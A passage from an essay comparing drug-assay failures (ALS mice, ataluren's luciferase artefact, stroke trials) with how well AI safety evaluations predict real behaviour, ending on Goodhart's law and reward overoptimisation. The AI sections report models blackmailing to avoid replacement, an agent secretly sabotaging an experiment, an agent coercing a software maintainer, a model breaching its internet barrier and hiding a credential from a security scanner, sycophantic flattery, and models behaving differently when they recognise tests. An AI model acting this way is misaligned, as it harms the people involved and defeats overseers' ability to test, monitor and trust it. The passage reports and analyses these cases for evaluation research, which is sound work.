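|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 49% | 24 to 28 | 1.9% | 40 |
| Celecoxib | 25% | 27 to 28 | 0.5% | 90 |
| Creatine | 20% | 12 | 0.7% | 40 |
| Minocycline | 16% | 7 | −0.6% | 48 |
| Ceftriaxone | 11% | 20 | 1.0% | 63 |
| Riluzole | 10% | 8 | 2.0% | 40 |

None of the gains in the retests was statistically significant. Scott and colleagues calculated that each retest had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, so bad luck is unlikely to explain all of the negative results. The retests could easily have missed effects of 1% or 2%.

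Chance alone would produce as many harmful results as helpful ones. The literature contained mostly helpful ones, probably because researchers seldom published the harmful ones. In several of the positive studies, the treated mice lived for about the normal 134 days and the control mice died early. Scott and colleagues suggest that the controls may have had another illness, which the drug relieved in the treated mice. Several of the drugs were antibiotics or reduced inflammation, which fits this explanation.

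The retest showed that the published experiments were unreliable, but it could not show whether the mouse predicts what happens in patients. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline failed in both the retest and human trials, which could mean that the mouse does predict patient outcomes and that careless experiments had hidden this. Checking that would require a positive control, and researchers had no usable one because no drug clearly worked in patients. Riluzole is a weak drug, and if it adds only 1% to a mouse's life, even more than 50 mice per group would be too few to detect the effect. Scott and colleagues also raise the possibility that the disease in these mice is so aggressive that only blocking SOD1 itself would help.

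*Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model*, another study with a negative result, argues that chance and selective publication probably can't explain so many positive findings. It suggests that the mouse may be a good model of ALS caused by SOD1 but a poor model of the other forms, which most patients have. Both explanations could be correct, since a laboratory could remove all the noise from its experiments and still get results that apply to only about 3% of patients.

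### Ataluren: a drug that acted on the readout

People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells stable. Most lose the ability to walk, and many die in their twenties of heart or breathing failure. In some patients the cause is a nonsense mutation, which puts a stop signal in the middle of the gene's instructions, so the cell stops making the protein before it is complete. A drug that made cells read past this signal, an effect called read-through, could restore the protein.

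PTC Therapeutics found ataluren, originally called PTC124, by screening for this effect. *Therapeutic suppression of premature termination codons* describes how Welch and colleagues tested about 800,000 compounds in HEK293 cells, the same kidney-derived line later used to find risdiplam. The cells carried a firefly luciferase gene with a false stop signal. If a compound caused read-through, the cells would make complete luciferase and produce more light. Ataluren did very well and seemed better than gentamicin, an antibiotic known to cause read-through.

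Auld and colleagues offered another explanation, that ataluren binds to luciferase and stabilises it. Cells occasionally read past a false stop signal without any drug, so the test cells already contained a little complete luciferase. They would normally break it down, but ataluren could protect it, causing it to build up. The binding is reversible, so some of the extra enzyme could still produce light when the researchers measured it. The cells would then glow more brightly even though the drug had not caused any read-through.

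A compound can inhibit an enzyme and still increase its signal because the two effects happen at different stages. While the cells are growing, the compound preserves the enzyme. During the measurement, any compound still attached blocks some of the light. *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)* reported the pattern these effects would produce. At a low concentration, ataluren raised the light to about 1.7 times the level in untreated cells, and at higher concentrations the light fell again. G418, a drug that does cause read-through, raised the light to about 148 times the untreated level.

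A more direct check is to use a different reporter. *Ataluren*, a review otherwise favourable to the drug, acknowledges that tests with luciferase from the sea pansy *Renilla* did not confirm read-through. Ataluren inhibits the firefly enzyme so potently that *High-Throughput Screening to Predict Chemical-Assay Interference* used it as the positive control in an assay for compounds that interfere with luciferase.

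The developers replied that luciferase assays weren't their only evidence. Welch and colleagues had also reported benefits in mdx mice, which have a nonsense mutation in the dystrophin gene and don't carry the firefly reporter. An artefact in the first screen can't explain those benefits. The company might therefore have found a useful drug by accident, and only trials could settle whether patients benefited.

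The trials have not convinced regulators. According to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*, the European Union authorised ataluren (Translarna) conditionally because its efficacy was uncertain, and required the company to collect more evidence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first advised against renewal in 2023 and repeated that advice after each of several further reviews. In its June 2024 opinion, EMA described the available data as comprehensive, found that they did not confirm the drug's effectiveness, and judged the balance of benefits and risks negative.

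The European Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025, though individual countries could still allow the drug's use under their own rules (PTC Therapeutics, 2025). France decided in June 2025 to stop paying for it (Institut de Myologie, *DMD*, 2025), but it remained approved for use in Britain's National Health Service after the Commission's decision. PTC withdrew its US application in February 2026, after the FDA told the company that its data were unlikely to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness (PTC Therapeutics, 2026). The drug is still on sale elsewhere. PTC reported revenue of $48.5 million from it for the third quarter of 2026, including an order from the Russian government.

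Ataluren may still cause read-through. It could restore a little dystrophin and fail in patients because the amount was too small or the muscle was already lost. But the strongest early evidence came from an assay that could give a positive result even if ataluren caused no read-through, and later studies have not provided equally strong evidence that it does.

Risdiplam came from the same company and was discovered using the same kind of cell and the same light-producing enzyme, luciferase. But its developers later tested it on patients' cells and volunteers' blood, and a compound that had only preserved luciferase would have failed those tests.

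### Telling the causes apart

Scannell and colleagues group a test's possible faults under three headings: how well it reproduces the biology of the disease, how well its doses and measurements match clinical use, and how carefully researchers run and analyse it. They ask separately about its domain of validity. This scheme needs a separate heading for artefacts like ataluren's, because the other remedies would not have caught them.

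| Broken link | Why a useless candidate scores well | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant system | It acts on biology that the patients' disease lacks | Compare the model with patients, or use a different model |
| Mismatched protocol | It needs a dose or timing that patients can't have, or improves a measure they don't care about | Repeat the test with realistic doses, delays and outcomes |
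| Noise and bias | Chance or the researchers' expectations favoured it | Repeat the test with more animals and with assessors who don't know which were treated |
| Artefact of the readout | It changes the signal without changing the disease process | Measure the same effect by another method |

A laboratory that misdiagnoses the fault will waste effort on the wrong fix. Repeating the ataluren screen would have produced the same bright cells, because the artefact was reproducible. Adding a second reporter would not have helped the ALS studies, which measured survival correctly but in too few mice. Running a stroke study blind, with hundreds of rats, would have given a more precise estimate of tirilazad's effect 10 minutes after a stroke, but not of its effect at the later times when patients received it.

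Large screens need a check for artefacts. If one compound in 10,000 stabilises luciferase, a library of 800,000 will contain 80 of them, all near the top of the list, and useful compounds may be rarer than that. Noise is a greater danger where each experiment is small and many laboratories work separately, as in ALS, because they publish the lucky results and leave most of the others unpublished.

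An irrelevant system is the hardest fault to show, because every model differs from patients in many ways, most of them harmless. The kidney cells looked far less relevant to their disease than the rats did to stroke, yet they led to risdiplam. Relevance also depends on the patient. The mouse leukaemias were a reasonable model for a child with leukaemia but a bad one for an adult with colon cancer.

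Research programmes often have several faults at once. Stroke research suffered from mismatched timing, small samples, unblinded assessment and selective publication, as well as the differences between rat and human brains. Correcting one of these would not necessarily have produced a drug that worked, so it is hard to tell from a single failure which fault mattered most.

### When the trial is at fault

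A drug can also fail in a trial for reasons unrelated to the assay. *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* attributes some of the stroke failures to trials that were too small or that admitted patients the drug was unlikely to help. *Rodent models of focal cerebral ischemia* also mentions poor patient selection and poor clinical assessment, alongside the faults of the animal work.

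Poor laboratory work can lead a company to run too small a trial. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If animal studies make a drug look twice as effective as it is, a company that plans its trial around them will enrol about a quarter of the patients it needs. The trial may then miss a real benefit, and people will wrongly conclude that the drug works in animals but not in patients.

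In depression trials, many patients improve on a placebo, many drop out, and a drug can take up to eight weeks to show an effect, so even a good antidepressant may not show a clear benefit over placebo. Companies also stop developing drugs for commercial reasons, as Novartis did with branaplam once other treatments for spinal muscular atrophy were available.

Counting every abandoned drug as an assay failure would therefore make assays look worse than they are. Separating the causes requires reviewing a programme after it ends, and companies have little incentive to pay for that. Stroke researchers reviewed their failures publicly. Scannell and colleagues contrast them with the companies that developed IGF1 receptor blockers, a class of cancer drugs, in a major effort that failed badly and then faded from view without a comparable review.

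## How well do behavioural evaluations predict what AI models do in use?

Clinical trials showed which drugs had failed, so researchers could go back and ask why the assays had wrongly predicted success. No single event reveals an AI model's failures in this way, but developers can compare a model's test results with its behaviour in use, and OpenAI has published such comparisons. Its forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour are fairly good, but its tests have missed new kinds of failure. There is hardly any evidence about how well tests predict failures that are both rare and serious.

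### The rule of 3 applied to a blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of agentic misalignment. An agent is a model that can act as well as answer, using tools such as an email account. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, where models under enough pressure took harmful actions to reach their goals or keep themselves running.

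The best-known scenario had already appeared in the system card for Claude 4, the developer's published account of its tests on the model. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the description. The model reads emails implying that the company will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can then threaten to reveal the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

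*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later version of the test. The model has up to 22 turns to list, read and send emails, starting from a fixed inbox of 11. A second language model then reads the transcript and marks whether the first model sent an email that used the affair to pressure the man having it.

By the rule of 3, the system is excellent. Anthropic tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4, which its customers could also use, so the test didn't rely on a stand-in, as a drug test does when it uses a rat in place of a patient. But a language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A business that builds a product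 on Claude and gives it another name is therefore running a slightly different system from the one Anthropic usually tests.

The stimulus is the weakest part. A threat to the model, a secret and a chance to exploit it appear together in one small inbox. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about fictional AIs before its safety training. If so, the scenario partly resembles the poison in the Parkinson's screen, because it adds a cause of bad behaviour that is mostly absent from ordinary use. The resemblance is only partial because a real user could also put a model in a dramatic situation.

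The readout is better because the grader scores an action that would be harmful if the people were real, which is closer to the endpoint than the model's stated opinion of blackmail. But a rate of 96% in this scenario doesn't establish the rate in any other situation, and nobody knows how often real agents encounter anything like it.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their method in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up with new scenarios. They call the failures they found early warning signs and stress that none was a real incident. They searched for scenarios that would make models fail, and often adjusted the details to suit the models they were testing. A low failure rate for another model may therefore only mean that they hadn't found the version that would make it fail. They ran each model 20 times, which is enough to show that a behaviour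 recurs but not to rank the models.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. So agents do sometimes try to coerce people outside simulations. But nobody has counted the agents that had their work rejected and didn't try to coerce anyone, so we can't use this case to judge how well the blackmail test predicts behaviour in use.

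A failure on such a test is more informative than a pass. It shows that the model can blackmail someone in at least one situation, while a pass shows only that this set-up no longer produces the behaviour. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation. But in the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for an expanded version. It did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and the suite contained only variants of three basic scenarios.

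### Where the comparison with drug research stops working

AI developers have some advantages over drug researchers. They can test the product itself and run it thousands of times at little cost, so they can avoid the small samples that made the ALS studies unreliable. They can give two models the same conversation and compare the replies. After release, they can apply the same grader to real conversations and, if they find a serious fault, withdraw the model within days.

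AI development has no equivalent of a phase III trial. The closest thing is an A/B test, in which a developer gives a new version to a random sample of users and compares their responses with everyone else's. Developers typically use these tests to find out which version people prefer. They could measure harm in the same way, but many of the worst harms are too rare for such a test to detect.

Suppose the current model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations and the new one does it twice as often. By the usual approximation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the standard 5% significance level, needs about 2.4 million conversations in each group. If the current model's rate were once in 10 million, the test would need a hundred times as many. A company with enough users could collect them, but it would be exposing those users to the harm it was trying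 to prevent.

AI models also fail in different ways. A model may deceive a user, leak a password or encourage a delusion, and a grader written to detect one of these failures will usually miss the others. A stroke trial, by contrast, has one main outcome, and doctors agree fairly well on how to measure it.

Human biology stays much the same from one drug programme to the next, so a laboratory can keep using an assay that has predicted well. AI developers replace their models every few months and change the instructions and tools around them in between. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and its successor. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.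 A test that matched a model's behaviour in its first month might not match it in the third.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The term covers several abilities. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, mention unprompted in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, or act differently because of that suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which of these they mean.

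There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier could achieve this moderate separation by picking up differences in style, but in the study of 37 models, the signal remained when the researchers rewrote the prompts to control for such differences.

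Williams and colleagues measured how aware GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, was of being tested, both in real conversations and in several standard tests. Separate copies of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. Automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. They also searched for what researchers call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone would oversee or score the model.

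| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test, when asked | Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | Metagaming in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of programming | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

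The first column shows what the model can do when asked, and the model relied mostly on obvious features of format. The other two columns are closer to what it does unprompted, but they may miss some awareness because they depend on the model writing its thoughts down. The model mentioned a test about 1,500 times as often in the scheming evaluations as in real use.

Suppose the developer's fine-tuned model recognises her sales scenarios as tests in 80% of runs and is always frank when it does. In the other 20%, it hides the fault one time in ten. She will measure a deception rate of 0.2 × 10% = 2%, the figure she was pleased with. If the model never mistakes customers for a test, its deception rate with them will be 10%.

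An evaluator could drop the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. This helps only if the model usually writes down such suspicions, and Anthropic doubted that Haiku 4.5 did.

It is less certain that awareness changes behaviour this much. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* cites studies from 2026 in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. This is only a correlation, and blatantly harmful requests could help explain it, since they may both look like tests and deserve refusal. The paper also cites stronger evidence from Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered the internal activity associated with awareness and found that the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness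 has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

Other experiments found little effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* told a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, that the blackmail scenario was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without this statement and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where in the prompt it appeared, which is no clear change. The model suspected a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement, so there was little suspicion to remove, and the result may not apply to models that often suspect one.

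Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), written partly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Lynch and colleagues report a possible example. In 11 of 20 runs set in a fictional AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. Eleven other models did anything similar in only one of 220 runs combined. Gemini also said it might be in a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. But it sabotaged the experiment almost as often in the runs where it didn't say so (4 of 8) as in those where it did (7 of 12), and these numbers are too small to settle whether awareness contributed to the sabotage.

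A developer who finds high evaluation awareness knows that her result is unreliable but not in which direction it is wrong. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists remedies such as making tests more like real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. Training itself can raise awareness. In one run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, it rose from 2% to 20.6%.

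### Forecasts checked against real use

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from past conversations with users. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast of the rate after release, and once the model is released, the same grader measures the actual rate. The published work covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

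This removes most of the contrived stimulus. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. Most forecasts for this model and two earlier ones were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Across all 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

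The 0.91 comes mainly from comparing different kinds of misbehaviour, whereas the ρ that measures predictive validity in Scannell and Bosley's model compares candidates with one another. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which are common. A developer choosing between two models needs to know which will deceive people less, and a high correlation of this kind doesn't show that the forecaster can predict that.

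On that question the team compared its method with two simpler ones. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The other extrapolates from "challenging prompts", a collection of conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, which exists for only nine of the 20 categories. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate:

| The simulation beat | In all categories | Where the rate changed by at least half |
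|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

Overall, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in categories where the rate had changed, which is when a forecast is most useful, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be. The comparison with challenging prompts is more encouraging. In categories where the rate changed by at least half, across the models studied, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. Developers select such prompts because they provoke failures, and this selection seems to have removed most of the prompts' ability to show whether a new model is better or worse in ordinary use.

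The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The large errors remained when the team repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use, so changes in what users were asking couldn't explain them. The main cause was a mismatch between the test environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The protocol was also part of the problem in the stroke experiments on tirilazad, and this is probably the easier kind of fault to fix.

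The same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If it misses subtle deception before release, it will miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues accept that they may be imperfect, and that detecting strategic deception often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intentions. The results show that the simulation predicts the grader's results in real use, which are not quite the same as a measure of harm.

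The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another language model simulate these services' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and records of past responses. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from each pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it did so 11.6% of the time. But the team had tuned the simulation against the same judge, so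 a different judge might tell real sessions from simulated ones more often.

Outsiders can't normally see a company's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. The test is weak, but other researchers can run it without a company's permission.

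### Two failures that the tests missed

The simulation forecasts kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought to look for or that an automated audit detects. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, a problem that the company's release tests didn't measure. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

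OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the sycophantic update. The update generally did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the positive evaluation and A/B results. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to withdraw it on Monday.

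Sycophancy could improve the A/B test's readout, because the test measured approval (thumbs up or down, preferences between two replies, and how much people used the product) and people often approve of being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. Training and testing therefore relied partly on the same signal, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the signal rewarded the wrong behaviour. This case closely fits Scannell and Bosley's warning about tests that agree with each other but not with the outcome.

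OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers, and it now allows their doubts to block a release. That seems sensible, but we can't tell from one case how well such doubts predict problems, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

The more recent case involves a model that could work unsupervised for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that employees' limited use of the model exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

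In one instance OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The task was a public contest in training small models quickly, and its instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results to the website. On another occasion it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

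Here the earlier tests had been used outside their domain of validity. They were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, and persistence is unlikely to cause trouble in a short task. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar gap at Anthropic, where safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat. That was enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not for models that used tools. Simulating past conversations might not have helped, since old conversations may not show what a model does with new abilities, as Williams and colleagues concede.

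OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It says that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is the kind of link a good assay needs, but it gives no figures. When it replayed some of the original situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a failed attempt, for no good reason, to get into other employees' computing resources, which another reviewer might have judged more severe.

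In both cases, real use revealed the problem when other tests had not. OpenAI could reverse both decisions quickly, and in the second case it had limited use to its own staff, although the model's submission still reached the public. A developer can't rely on real use to detect a failure that would be disastrous the first time it happened.

### Benchmarks and the abilities they are supposed to measure

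Tests of dangerous abilities raise the same problem. Developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can use to score a model. Psychologists ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its score measures the quality it is named after, such as reasoning or honesty. Construct validity depends partly on whether the score predicts performance elsewhere.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost all had at least one weakness. Just over half of the articles (53%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers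 of the rest couldn't easily tell whether differences between models were due to chance.

Safety benchmarks can also measure concepts that people define in different ways. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 48% used a contested definition. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of such a concept, so two developers could both report progress on it and mean different things.

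These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately well. The sample also ends in 2024 and includes only conference papers, not the private tests that companies run before a release. Still, few of these researchers had checked their tests against the outcome, as Horvath and colleagues asked drug laboratories to do with their assays.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a statistical check that doesn't require knowing the outcome. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks of something else. This can catch a benchmark that measures nothing in particular. But scores can also correlate because the benchmarks share a quirk, as the developer's five sets of sales scenarios could.

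### A laboratory trial of help from AI

Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised the fear that they could help an amateur make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, similar to a clinical trial, that tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

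The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

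| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

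Hong and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and these results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. In one task the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

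By the rule of 3, the benchmarks had a relevant system, but their readout was far from the endpoint. They scored the model's answers, while the risk depends on what a person manages to do with those answers. The trial's readout was much closer to the endpoint, but it was still a substitute because the researchers provided the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks.

Even if a benchmark overstates how much help a beginner gets, it could still rank models correctly. Testing this would require trials of several models with different scores. This trial couldn't do so because participants could switch freely among all the available models.

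The null result is also compatible with AI having helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The interval for AI's effect on a typical task runs from a modest reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The trial is an even weaker guide to later models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, beginners are getting more practice at using them, and developers are building specialised biology tools on top of them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. They finished the trial in August 2025 and published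 it quickly, in February 2026, but by then developers had already begun to replace the models that participants used.

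## What happens when a model is trained until it passes the evaluation?

Once a developer has trained a model to do well on an evaluation, a good score on it is weaker evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, the model did better on that test but no better on a separate set of tests. Training against several different evaluations at once has worked better, and the gains have carried over to new tests. Nobody has yet checked whether they carry over to real use.

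### Measuring, selecting and training

The developer with the sales scenarios could run them only to record how often the model hides the fault. Measuring doesn't change the model, so the score predicts the model's behaviour with customers no better or worse than it did before.

She could also try twenty fine-tuning recipes and keep the one with the best score. Under the normal model used earlier for drug candidates, the expected true gain is ρ times the gain in score, with both measured in standard deviations. The best of twenty scores is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so if ρ is 0.5, she can expect a true gain of about 0.93. With 1,000 recipes, the figures would be 3.24 and 1.62. The score overstates the improvement, but under the normal model, trying more recipes always increases the expected true gain.

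If a developer trains a model on the evaluation scenarios and rewards it whenever the grader marks an answer as candid, the grader's scores may stop correlating with honesty. Suppose half of a model's answers are honest, and that 80% of the honest answers and 20% of the dishonest ones sound candid. A grader that scores only tone then has a correlation of 0.6 with honesty. If the developer discards every answer that doesn't sound candid, 80% of the remaining answers are honest, up from 50%. If she instead trains the model to sound candid every time without changing what it tells people, every answer passes but still only half are honest. The grader was useful because the original model sounded candid more often when it was honest, and the training removed that difference.

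Optimising a hit falls between selection and training. Chemists keep the best variants, but they also design new molecules in response to the last round of scores. In the Parkinson's screen, a team that started from a compound that kept the poison out of the neurons would probably have ended up with a very effective blocker of the protein that lets the poison in, and each round would have looked like progress.

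### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

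| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The best of twenty recipes is less good than its score |
| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Somebody changes the score, or something linked to it, without changing the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks, and they have learned nothing more |
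| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Regressional failures affect any imperfect measure and are the easiest kind to allow for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which won't produce the best team. Someone who knows how strongly height predicts skill can work out how much to discount it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they depend on what happens outside the observed range.

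Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention. Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal Goodhart failures, but causal ones require someone to change the system. Training a model involves both selection and intervention, because it favours high-scoring behaviour and changes the process that produces it. Ataluren also seems to have been a causal failure, since it acted on the enzyme that produced the assay's light signal.

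Selection can therefore also fail badly if the normal model is wrong about extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. When large errors are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from them, and raising the score further can even harm the goal.

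### The point at which better scores mean worse answers

The best-known experiment on this question concerns reward models. People can't grade millions of answers, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

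To see whether the answers really improve, researchers would have to keep asking people, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models as imperfect proxies for it. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured the gold reward throughout.

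The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. This selects among answers without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the model's parameters change so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

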